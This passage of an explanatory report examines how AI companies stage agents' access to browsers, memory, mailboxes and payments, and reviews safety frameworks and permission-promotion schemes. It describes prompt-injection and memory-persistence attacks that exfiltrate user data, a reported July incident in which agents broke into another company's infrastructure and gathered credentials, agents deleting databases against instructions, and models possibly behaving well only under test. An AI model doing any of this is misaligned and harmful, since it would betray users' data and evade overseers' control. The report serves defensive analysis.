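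Other withdrawals were replacements. OpenAI closed the Operator website after building its functions into ChatGPT agent, and then replaced ChatGPT agent with Work. In July 2026 it gave users of Atlas, its web browser, a month to move to other products. Agents lost little access in these cases because the successors could generally do more.

Replacing a product can still leave data behind. Atlas did not transfer bookmarks and history automatically, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to recover anything users did not export. The shutdown also created a less protected copy of any passwords users exported. Anyone who opens the exported file can read them, so OpenAI tells users to delete it after importing it elsewhere.

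Users can also restrict their own access. Since June 2026, anyone signed in to ChatGPT has been able to turn on Lockdown Mode. But users who want fewer interruptions choose looser restrictions, and OpenAI has cited their choices when relaxing a default.

### Risk, product readiness and competition

If OpenAI had released the riskiest access most slowly, subscribers to the $20 plan should have waited longest for it. The release dates don't show that pattern:

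| Access | First users | All Plus subscribers | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 23 March 2023 | 12 May 2023 | 50 |
| Code execution, offline | 23 March 2023 | 6 July 2023 | 105 |
| Memory | 13 February 2024 | 29 April 2024, except Europe and Korea | 76 |
| Control of a web browser | 23 January 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 175 |
| Purchases in the chat | 29 September 2025 | 29 September 2025, US only | 0 |
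| Bank data, read-only | 15 May 2026 | 26 June 2026, US only | 42 |
| Signed-in websites in Work | 25 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 0 |
| Dots | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026, supported regions | 64 |

These are the dates on which OpenAI began each release, and some releases took days or weeks to reach everyone. The wait for code that ran offline in a sandbox was twice as long as for browsing, although the code could do less to the outside world. OpenAI introduced purchases without first trying them with a smaller group, and free users in the US could make them from the first day.

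The purchases were less risky than that suggests. ChatGPT found the product, but a person had to press "Buy" and confirm the delivery and payment details, so the agent could not spend money by itself. OpenAI had also run browser agents for more than a year and a half before it allowed access to signed-in websites. A company that learns from one release can reasonably hold a shorter trial for the next.

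The influence of risk is clearer in what OpenAI left out of each release. It granted the access that was easier to stop or undo and held back the rest. The first browser couldn't submit forms, and the first sandbox couldn't reach the internet. Operator refused bank transactions. When ChatGPT gained access to bank data in 2026, it could analyse a user's spending but couldn't pay bills, move money or place trades.

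Even here, the order doesn't match a ranking by risk. ChatGPT could help someone buy a product eight months before it could read their bank transactions. Reading transactions moves no money, but it required secure connections to banks, which OpenAI obtained through the company Plaid. Once disclosed, bank data also can't be taken back, so it isn't obvious which of the two should have come first.

OpenAI has repeatedly delayed memory, connected accounts and computer control in Europe without explaining why in its release notes. Pro users in Lyon, for example, got their dots two months later than those in Chicago. Settings have also differed. In 2025, European users had to turn on ChatGPT's use of past chats, while users elsewhere who already had memory on got it automatically. Stricter privacy and technology laws are the likely reason for these differences. How agents behave has little to do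 with them, since a dot is as likely to send the wrong email in Lyon as in Chicago.

Early access has also depended on price. OpenAI has often started with Pro subscribers, who pay several times as much as Plus subscribers. The company can watch this small group closely, but their fees also pay for the computing that demanding new features need. Nothing suggests that they are better than other users at noticing when an agent goes wrong.

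Competition is the hardest influence to prove, since companies don't say that they released something because a rival had. Between October 2024 and January 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all announced agents that could operate a browser or computer, and that timing suggests competition played a part. But models at several companies may also have become good enough at the same time, and the dates fit both explanations.

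The same uncertainty applies to always-on agents. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October 2026 that Muse, a rival to dots, had more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada after a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). Muse therefore launched in early September, a few weeks before dots. OpenAI must have been building dots long before then, so it can't have created them in response to Muse, though Muse may have affected how fast OpenAI moved them to a cheaper plan.

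The companies have published much more about why they imposed limits than about why they removed them. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it supported its switch to auto mode in Claude Code with a study comparing its classifier with human reviewers. When OpenAI stopped asking for permission each time ChatGPT used newly connected health records, it said this was because more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen not to be asked.

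## What must be shown before access is widened

OpenAI cited users' choices when it relaxed its rule on health records. Those choices show what people prefer, but a company deciding whether to give an agent more access also needs to know how the agent will behave with it. The natural place to look for a rule about widening access is in the safety frameworks published by the largest AI developers, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do before going ahead.

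### Capability thresholds and access thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its central table lists four thresholds and the safeguards each calls for. Three of the thresholds depend on a model's ability to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, to replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones, and to automate the work of top research teams.

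The remaining threshold depends partly on access. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that are moderately capable of pursuing goals on their own and hiding what they do. The same model could therefore meet the threshold inside an AI company but not in a travel office. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

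A developer with such systems should make a strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. As long as the danger is barely plausible, the developer can point to the model's limited abilities. Once the model is more capable, the argument will probably need other support: restrictions on what models can access inside the company, monitoring, tests of whether a model could commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive people.

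The policy sets no separate conditions for network, memory or payment access, and an office assistant with a mailbox and a company card would fall far below a threshold about global catastrophe. Anthropic also generally uses "irreversible sabotage" to mean sabotage that nobody notices, whereas an email to the wrong client is irreversible even if everyone notices at once.

Anthropic recommends these arguments to the whole industry and expects to make them itself, but it doesn't guarantee that it will. Its original 2023 policy was stricter. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations, arguing that if one developer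 paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

Anthropic can also pause in cases the policy doesn't cover. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Such a pause keeps new models from customers but doesn't change which accounts or tools existing models can use.

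The policy's reporting rules may affect access more than its thresholds do. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that describes its safeguards and any noteworthy changes to them. If one report counts a limit on access as a safeguard and Anthropic then removes that limit, it must disclose the removal, normally in the next report. OpenAI published no explanation when its requirement to supervise ChatGPT agent on sensitive sites disappeared. But Anthropic's rule covers only limits that matter to catastrophic risks, so the company could stop requesting approval for calendar invitations without reporting the change.

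A separate document covers everyday uses. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes a version, in force since 12 November, that adds controls for autonomous physical actions by Claude and clarifies the requirements for high-risk uses in areas like health and finance. The rules govern how customers may use Claude and don't set tests it must pass before Anthropic gives it a new tool.

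The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also start from capability. They define levels of dangerous ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and tie stronger safeguards to those levels. Stix and colleagues note that Google DeepMind also committed to assessing abilities that a model could use to "undermine human control". All three companies therefore base their conditions mainly on what a model could do. Anthropic's threshold for sensitive assets is the clearest case of a condition that also depends on what the model is connected to.

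### Starting from access instead

Stix and colleagues recommend that decision-makers start with the environment the model runs in, because researchers don't yet understand well how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control. It is easier to find out which credentials a model holds than what it would try to do with them.

Besides limiting an agent's affordances and permissions, they would have decision-makers examine its deployment context, meaning what people use it for and in what environment. High-stakes settings include critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. Decision-makers should also work out how a failure could spread through connected systems. For instance, a seemingly harmless assistant that books travel for an electricity company would become more dangerous if someone connected it to the system that sends out repair crews.

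Stix and colleagues recommend considering every action each affordance could enable and what could go wrong, then using permissions to reduce the risk. A company can do this for a calendar tool, which has a short list of functions, but not for a command line, where it can list only what the agent's programs could reach.

Stix and colleagues also argue that AI systems might still occasionally malfunction even if researchers solved alignment, which is a reason not to rely on tests of a model's intentions. The agent that helped delete Grigorev's course platform and its database didn't need a hidden goal to do so, and could have done the same even if a company had first shown that it meant well.

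The playbook is more useful for identifying access an agent shouldn't have than for deciding when to give it more. It advises decision-makers to weigh the benefits of extra permissions against the risk of reduced human oversight, but doesn't set a standard of conduct the agent must meet before receiving them.

### Monitored reasoning as a condition of using tools

In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. This means monitoring the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. For models in the more powerful Astra class, which may have what OpenAI calls "cyber-critical" capabilities, the requirement also covers other work in which the model has tools.

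OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. When the monitoring system flags a model's action as misaligned or dangerous, it pages researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Pausing was not the default in June, when staff let a run continue after an alert.

Before the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in. This estimate may overstate how well the monitoring would catch something new, because during the investigation OpenAI improved the monitor to better recognise the kinds of behaviour that had just occurred.

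The method works only if models write down what they are doing. In July they often did, even when they suspected their actions were unauthorised. A model that learned to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning would be much harder to catch.

This rule comes closest of the three companies' published conditions to making access depend on a safeguard. But it treats all tools alike. It requires the same monitoring for a model with an offline calculator as for one with an open browser, so it can't help a company decide which of the two tools to grant first.

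### Laws and official guidance

According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act build on company frameworks. Unsurprisingly, lawmakers have also concentrated on severe risks from powerful models. Stix and colleagues report that SB 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk to assess and mitigate. Neither, as they describe it, sets conditions for giving an agent a particular kind of access.

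A US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control to include cases where a system breaks its operators' rules, changes safety constraints without authorisation, or operates beyond the scope they intended. Read literally, this would cover the agent that deleted SaaStr's records after being told to change nothing. Stix and colleagues would probably call that deletion a "deviation", their category for events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain.

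Official definitions of loss of control also differ on whether it must be permanent. Under the EU code, it need not be. The International AI Safety Report, which experts wrote for governments, uses the term only when there is no clear way to regain control. If an agent's owner cut off its access within an hour, the incident could therefore count as loss of control under the code but not under the report.

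Guidance written for agents is newer. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in 2026. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) considers such frameworks too general to settle how an agent should move from one degree of autonomy to the next. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology described agents' identity and authorisation as an emerging standards problem in a 2026 concept paper.

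OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, gives more concrete advice. Shajari cites its recommendation to check authorisation again for each action, so that an agent can't complete a purchase under a spending limit that somebody has since lowered. OWASP also recommends limiting permissions by task and time. These measures would keep an agent within its current limits, but a company would still need a way to decide when to raise them.

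### Promotion one skill at a time

Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, propose a rule for raising those limits. In their design, an agent has a separate level for each skill, so the office assistant could send hotel enquiries by itself while still only drafting refund requests.

| Level | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Studies how people do the work, without producing anything | Guides the agent's conclusions |
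| L0, sandbox | Writes isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Prepares work for real use | Approves each item before it has any outside effect |
| L2, autonomous | Acts alone under monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

A person can move the agent from observation to L0 after a set number of sessions. Each later promotion depends on the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The software calculates the rate over successive batches of the agent's work, and a promotion has to meet these conditions:

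- The rate is lower than it was three batches earlier.
- The rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
- If the company has a validated way to score quality, enough of the latest outputs reach an acceptable score.
- A person explicitly authorises the promotion.

Suppose the company checks hotel emails in batches of 50 and sets the limit for corrections at 5%. Staff correct eight emails in the first batch, then six, three and two. The latest correction rate is 4%, which is below both the limit and the 16% rate three batches earlier. If the emails also pass any quality scoring, the manager may promote the assistant, but doesn't have to.

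If the assistant had needed no corrections from the start, it could never qualify under the requirement to improve, because its correction rate could not fall below the zero recorded three batches earlier. A company could fix this by dropping the requirement for agents whose rate is already very low.

The software automatically lowers the agent's level for a skill if the correction rate rises above a second limit, or if the agent's work becomes too different from what it has handled before. To regain the level, the agent must meet all the conditions again, and a person must authorise it again.

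Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of mistakes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, an assistant that got 15 of every 100 emails wrong would have a correction rate of about 2%, well under the 5% limit. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention.

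The problem gets worse after promotion. At L2, people look only at exceptions, so the correction rate could fall just because they see less of the assistant's work, and a falling rate wouldn't trigger a demotion. The company would have to keep checking a random sample of the work or rely on the other trigger.

A single credential can also cover several skills. The assistant needs the same mailbox to send hotel enquiries and refund requests. If it holds a token that can send any email, only the surrounding software enforces its L1 status for refunds, and an attacker who obtained the token could ignore the levels.

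Weber and Taneja haven't tested the promotion rule. In their pilot, one AI model scored another's written answers to 40 to 60 prompts per condition. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system learned an expert's methods. It fell to 0.930 on unfamiliar topics and recovered when the software switched to a different way of producing answers. This shows that software can detect and correct a drop in an AI judge's scores, but not that agents promoted under the rule would behave well.

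### A readiness score

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, leave the human out and calculate an agent's level from a single score. The inputs are trust (T), the stability of the agent's operation (S) and the risk of its situation (R), each between 0 and 1:

readiness = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

With trust of 0.8, stability of 0.7 and risk of 0.3, the score is 0.40 + 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.55. Boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 separate six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The score is above the first three boundaries, so the agent starts at level 3.

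It is harder for an agent to move up a level than to move down. To reach level 4, it has to score at least 0.70 three times in a row, which is the 0.65 boundary plus a margin of 0.05. If its score drops by more than 0.10 in one step, the software immediately lowers it to the level that matches the new score. For example, a drop from 0.55 to 0.40 would put it at level 2.

The formula gives some strange results. An agent with perfect trust and stability in the riskiest possible situation scores 0.60. Most companies would want to restrict that agent, yet it scores higher than the one in the example. No agent can be promoted to level 5, which requires 0.85, because the highest possible score is 0.80. Shihab and colleagues chose the weights and boundaries as design values and didn't calibrate them against data.

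A more serious problem is that an agent can keep its access level while its score slowly declines. If the score falls from 0.55 to 0.15 in eight equal steps, no single drop exceeds 0.10, so the agent keeps level 3 even though its score now matches level 0.

Shihab and colleagues measured this with 100 computer-generated histories of trust, stability and risk. They compared their rule with a symmetric one, which needs three readings in a row to lower a level as well as to raise it. The table gives the average number of intervals, out of 20, in which the agent's level was higher than its score justified.

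| How the decline happened | Readiness rule | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The readiness rule handled a sudden failure much better and a gradual one much worse. Gradual decline is a realistic risk for an office assistant, which might pick up bad habits one at a time through its memory. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that responds to how low the score is as well as how fast it falls, but they haven't tested it.

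An agent's level can also depend more on its past than on its present condition. In one case, two agents with the same trust, stability and risk were at levels 0 and 3 because each had kept its previous level. A manager who saw only the levels would wrongly conclude that one agent was currently much more trustworthy.

These tests involved no AI agents, and the levels have no permissions attached. Before using the formula, a company would have to make the difficult decisions itself, such as how to measure trust and whether level 3 allows sending email or spending money.

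### Evidence that stops applying

Shajari's proposal accounts for changing circumstances by allowing an agent's access to rest only on evidence that is both valid and applicable. Evidence is valid if it is genuine and not out of date, and applicable if the conditions under which it was gathered still hold.

Suppose the company tests its assistant thoroughly in March and then switches to a newer model in April. The March results are still accurate, but they describe a different system. Shajari's software would find the permissions that depended on those results and check whether the remaining evidence still supports them. The assistant might lose permission to send email by itself but keep permission to write drafts.

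The same can happen when the agent hasn't changed. Shajari's main example is a trading agent that its owner has tested in calm markets. If prices begin to swing violently, the tests no longer apply, and the software can reduce the size of the agent's trades, require human approval or allow it only to make recommendations. Access can grow again when new evidence supports it, but however well the agent performs, its access can't exceed a ceiling set by the person or organisation it works for.

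This condition for promotion is more general than Weber and Taneja's because it doesn't specify a correction rate or a number of successful tasks. Whoever sets the policy must decide which evidence is enough for each permission, so two companies could look at the same test results and grant different access.

Persistent memory makes the approach demanding. Shajari treats changes to an agent's memory and learned skills as possible reasons to reconsider its access. An assistant that saves something every day is in a sense a slightly different system every day, and a company can't repeat its tests each morning. Shajari suggests three ways to respond to a change that matters:

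- Restrict the agent until new tests are complete.
- Keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies.
- Keep all existing access if the original tests already covered changes of that kind.

For the last of these, the company would have to test the assistant with many different memories, including false ones. Tests with only an empty memory wouldn't cover the version that had saved a malicious website's rule about receipts.

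Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced the agent's access when evidence stopped applying, restored it when the evidence recovered, and rejected orders approved under limits that had since changed. The tests were scripted scenarios in a single field, written to check that the software followed its own rules. The approach also requires someone to record what each piece of evidence relies on. Detecting a change that nobody anticipated is still an open research problem.

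### From narrow access to wide access

All these promotion rules assume that an agent's record at one level helps predict its behaviour at the next. This is most reasonable when the work stays the same and only the approval changes. For example, an assistant at L1 drafts the same hotel enquiries it would send at L2, so its drafts are direct evidence of what hotels would receive.

Even a clean record doesn't rule out regular serious mistakes. If the assistant writes 300 drafts without a serious mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 50 emails a day, that would mean one serious mistake every two days on average. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers would have noticed any serious mistake and that future emails will resemble past ones.

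Drafts can't show how the assistant would handle replies. Once it sends email by itself, strangers can write back, argue with it or hide instructions in their messages. A month of good drafting also wouldn't show what it would do with a credential it came across, if the drafting environment contained none. An agent can't misuse an opportunity it doesn't have, so its good conduct under narrow access is partly a result of the limits.

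OpenAI's investigation of the July incident found that agents behaved differently as their circumstances changed. Agents that used more reasoning effort on very hard tasks sometimes turned to riskier strategies, so short tests on easy tasks would have missed the problem. Messages from other agents also influenced them. Some agents stopped working on their own task and began collecting credentials and access for the group, which could hardly have happened in a test of one isolated agent.

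Agents in the same situation did not all behave the same way. Some read the message board, concluded that the others were doing something unethical, and refused to join in. If OpenAI had tested only a handful of agents, it might have seen only ones that refused. A company needs many runs to find a rare but serious behaviour, and even more if the behaviour depends on an unusual combination of events.

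Test results can also depend on the software around a model. OpenAI's models were far less likely to break into infrastructure with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. In Shajari's terms, a good result stays valid but may stop applying when a developer connects the same model to different software.

A capable model might also behave well because it has recognised a test. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. A model seeking more access would have a reason to behave well until it was granted, and a low correction rate wouldn't reveal this. Monitoring the model's reasoning might reveal it, as long as the model still writes that reasoning down accurately.

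Bad conduct under narrow access seems more informative than good conduct. OpenAI later found that attempts to search for hidden files, inspect network settings and test the limits of tools had become more frequent during one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the July incident. These attempts were minor compared with breaking into another company, but they were similar in kind, and training had rewarded some of them. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later.

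A company could therefore treat small infractions as a strong reason to withhold wider access, and a clean record as a weaker reason to grant it. It can gather more evidence by testing the assistant in a closed copy of the wider environment, with an imitation mailbox, planted credentials and hostile messages. Like the outside tests of Operator on fake websites, this may miss the worst cases. But it can reveal misuse before the assistant has real access, provided that the copy is in fact closed and the assistant can't tell it from the real environment.

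## Which order to prefer

Each new grant of access changes what an agent can do with the grants it already has, so the whole set has to be judged every time one is added. A company could run sound tests of its assistant with a browser, then with a memory, then with a mailbox, find nothing wrong each time, and still end up with an assistant that sends clients' budgets to strangers.

### Harmless alone, dangerous together

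An agent that is allowed to read a confidential document, summarise text and post to an outside service can do all three in a row, pass the permission check at every step, and still send the document's contents out of the company. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this permission laundering in *ChainCaps*. In their system, each piece of data carries limits on where it may go, and anything made from two pieces may go only where both could. A summary that combines public fares with a client's budget therefore keeps the budget's restrictions. This works only for data movements the system can see, and it relies on correct descriptions of each tool.

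Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves with just three capabilities that two agents can each pass a safety check alone but fail it as a pair. One agent has the first capability, the other has the second, and the third is forbidden and can be reached only by combining the first two. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such cases for decades, and claims only to have formalized them for AI agents. Of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier capabilities at once. This suggests that agents routinely combine capabilities, though it doesn't measure how many of the combinations were dangerous.

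In Spera's model, removing a capability from a safe set never makes the set unsafe. A company could therefore list the smallest dangerous combinations and check each new grant against them, though the list could become very long for an agent with many tools.

The same problem defeats attempts to certify agents one at a time. Suppose an inspector wants a list of approved agents such that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on it. Two dangerous programs are each split in half, and four agents hold one half each. A half of one program is harmless with a half of the other, so the inspector has to approve both agents in every mismatched pair. That puts all four agents on the list, including the pairs whose halves fit together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses a similar argument to show that a system's safety can't follow from the safety of its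 individual agents. Someone who could read every agent's context would have a better chance of noticing the match, but the agents may belong to different companies.

### The lethal trifecta

For an office assistant, the combination that matters most has had a name since June 2025. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all of the following:

- access to private data
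- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it collect the data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison lists 17 reports of such attacks on real products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left.

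These three ingredients don't match the five kinds of access a company would put in order. A mailbox alone supplies all three, since it holds private mail, receives messages from strangers and can send messages out. A company might stage network, memory and payment access over a year, then complete the trifecta in one afternoon by connecting Outlook. To order the grants sensibly, it would have to split mailbox access into smaller grants, such as reading mail from known senders, writing drafts, and sending to approved addresses.

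A route for data to leave can also be hard to recognise. Willison describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak data through a seemingly harmless ability to email its own user without approval. The email could contain an image stored on an outside website, and when the user opened the message, the request for the image could carry data to that site. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved sites, but these included Anthropic's own service, so a hidden instruction could have the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account there.

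Filters that try to spot hostile instructions are a weak substitute for removing an ingredient. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a study in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Most of the defences had originally been reported to let almost no attacks through. When the researchers let attackers adapt to each defence, attacks on most of them succeeded more than 90% of the time, and human attackers in a prize competition beat all 12.

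### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it covers deleting a file or paying a bill as well as sending data. Willison welcomed this, since the trifecta describes only data theft.

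One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant much like the one in the office. It searches the web (A) and knows the traveller's private details (B), so Meta restricts C. A person confirms every reservation or payment, and the assistant opens only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has constructed itself.

Soon after publishing *New prompt injection papers*, Willison updated it with an objection to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data. For example, text on a web page could cause it to post spam or attack another site. One of the rule's creators accepted the point, changed the diagram and described the rule as a minimum.

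Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. Agents deleted the databases of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club by mistake, without any attack.

Within a session, the rule allows an agent to start with A and C, browsing the open web, and then move to private systems, provided the software first permanently cuts off its communications. The office assistant could compare fares online, be disconnected, and then open the client's budget to see which fare fits. If it opened the budget first, instructions on a hostile page could lead it to send out the figures while it was still connected.

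### How memory makes history matter

Meta's limit applies to one session, and a new session is supposed to start with a fresh context. An agent with persistent memory doesn't start fresh. Suppose the assistant reads websites in the morning without access to private data. In the afternoon it works with the company's client files and can send email, but it can't open websites or incoming mail. Each session has only two of the three properties. But if the morning session can write to memory that the afternoon session reads, a hostile instruction from a website can pass between them. The company would have to treat any stored text that came from outside as an untrustworthy input for as long as it stays in memory.

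A malicious instruction can sit in an agent's memory for a long time and still work. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) sent one hostile message to a simulated email assistant. The message planted an instruction to forward what the user said once they mentioned a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. After 100 ordinary sessions, the attack still succeeded up to 85% of the time on GPT-5-mini and up to 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory design. These are close to worst cases, because the attackers knew how the assistant worked and used software to refine each message for up to 40 rounds. Four defences reduced the success rate to between 0% and 5% in most set-ups, but some of them also prevented the assistant from doing useful work.

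Memory and network access create different problems depending on which comes first. Suppose the company turns on memory in January but allows no outside connection until July. For six months, staff tell the assistant where they live, why a colleague needs a ground-floor room and how much each client will pay, and none of it can leave. Once browsing is allowed in July, an attacker can use the first hostile page the assistant reads to try to extract six months of secrets at once. The same network access would have put far less at risk in January.

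In the opposite order, the assistant gets web access in January and memory in July. Until July, instructions from any hostile pages it reads normally disappear from its context when the session ends. After that, they can persist in memory. Some memory systems also build a profile from old chats, so if the company has kept the January conversations, an instruction from a page read in January could end up in a memory that didn't exist at the time.

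If memory came first, the company can review it and delete what the assistant doesn't need before connecting the network. If network access came first, the company can exclude old conversations that contain outside text before turning on memory. But once both are on, the assistant can store hostile text and leak secrets, whichever was turned on first.

A leak of this kind affected Claude in 2026. To stop hostile pages from extracting what Claude remembered about a user, Anthropic had limited Claude's web tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but the tool could also follow links on pages it had opened. According to Willison, Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out answers by following them. This revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the site. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following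 links of this kind.

A third grant can activate something the assistant stored under the first two. The security company Palo Alto Networks calls memory a fourth ingredient of the trifecta, and its *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) describes attacks that wait in memory until the agent's "internal state, goals, or tool availability align". An instruction to pay a false invoice could sit in the office assistant's memory from June and have no effect until the assistant gets a payment card in September.

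### Most reversible first

One way to choose an order is to start with the actions that are easiest to undo, using reversibility classes like those of Waghmare and Sufi to rank them. *Authorization you build*, a set of slides from a 2026 UT Austin course, pairs a similar ranking with controls. Under these controls, an agent may read files and edit its own working copy automatically, and it notifies people when it creates a shared draft. A person has to approve each email or published grade, and deleting data normally takes two people.

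This rule makes most sense at the start, when the company knows least about the agent, because the company can correct the early mistakes as long as somebody notices them. Code execution in a throwaway container and drafts in a mailbox both suit the rule well.

Following the rule strictly would give odd results, though. An agent would have to be allowed to make a refundable €2,000 hotel booking before it could send the hotel a thank-you note, because disclosure is irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues list 11 characteristics to consider when delegating a task, including reversibility, how serious a failure would be and how easily somebody can check the result.

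A worse problem is that the ranking puts reading first. Reading a client file changes nothing, and neither does reading a stranger's email, so an agent would get access to both almost immediately, and with them two of the trifecta's three ingredients. If the ranking also counts opening a web page as reading, the agent has all three before anyone has let it change anything.

### Least harmful first

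Government advice mostly favours starting with whatever could do the least damage. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the paper's advice to deploy agents "incrementally, beginning with clearly defined low‑risk tasks".

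This rule handles the thank-you note better because it compares the size of the possible loss. It covers an agent's own mistakes as well as attacks. A company can also apply it without a theory of how agents fail, by asking what the worst outcome would be and whether it could bear it.

An order is difficult to set because the worst outcome of each kind of access depends on what else the agent has. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes software that gives every tool a risk level. Tools that only read are low-risk and need no authorisation, while those that send, delete, share, pay or update are medium- or high-risk and stay hidden from the agent until the required authorisation is in place. Hiding the sending tools would prevent many attacks. But once the agent has a sending tool for a legitimate reason, the "low-risk" mailbox and web page become the other two parts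 of the trifecta.

A grant can also become more harmful after the company has assessed it. The agencies describe a procurement agent with access to finances, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only once, at installation, and other agents gradually come to rely on its decisions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it can alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The tool might have been low-risk when it was connected, but the organisation did not reassess it afterwards.

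### Dangerous combinations last

A company could instead identify the most dangerous combinations of access and order its grants so that those combinations come last, or never. For the office assistant, this might mean allowing a few capped purchases before allowing memory and open browsing together, even though purchasing looks riskier than memory.

This directly addresses what the two rankings leave out, and it doesn't require trusting the model's judgement. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode similarly restricts the route out, whatever instructions a hostile page contains. Willison considers the route out the easiest of the three ingredients to restrict without making an agent much less useful.

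But putting a combination last only delays it, and many useful tasks need it. To file an expense claim, the assistant may have to read a hotel's email, look up private details and submit a form. A company that never grants the full combination must give up such tasks or pay somebody to approve each one.

Bans on combinations can also block harmless tasks. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested three such bans on 600 invented office tasks from a fictional company with six departments. One ban prevented agents in most departments from having both database access and the ability to make web requests. Applied to everything a department's agents were allowed to use, the bans reduced risk-weighted access in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. They had no effect in the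 other three departments.

Only one of the 57 blocked tasks needed both permissions in the forbidden pair. In the other 56, the agent lost web access because its department was also allowed to read a database or uploaded files, even though the task didn't need that permission. Noyan suggests tracking which permissions an agent uses and blocking one permission in a pair only after the agent has used the other. That should avoid most of the needless blocks, but Noyan hasn't tested it.

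### Access for one task at a time

Permissions granted in stages normally stay in place. The alternative is to give the agent only the permissions each task needs and remove them afterwards. Companies have long accepted least privilege as an ideal for their employees, but nobody has time to issue new permissions for every task, so employees get whatever their role might require. An agent's task usually arrives as text, so software can read it and select the permissions in well under a second.

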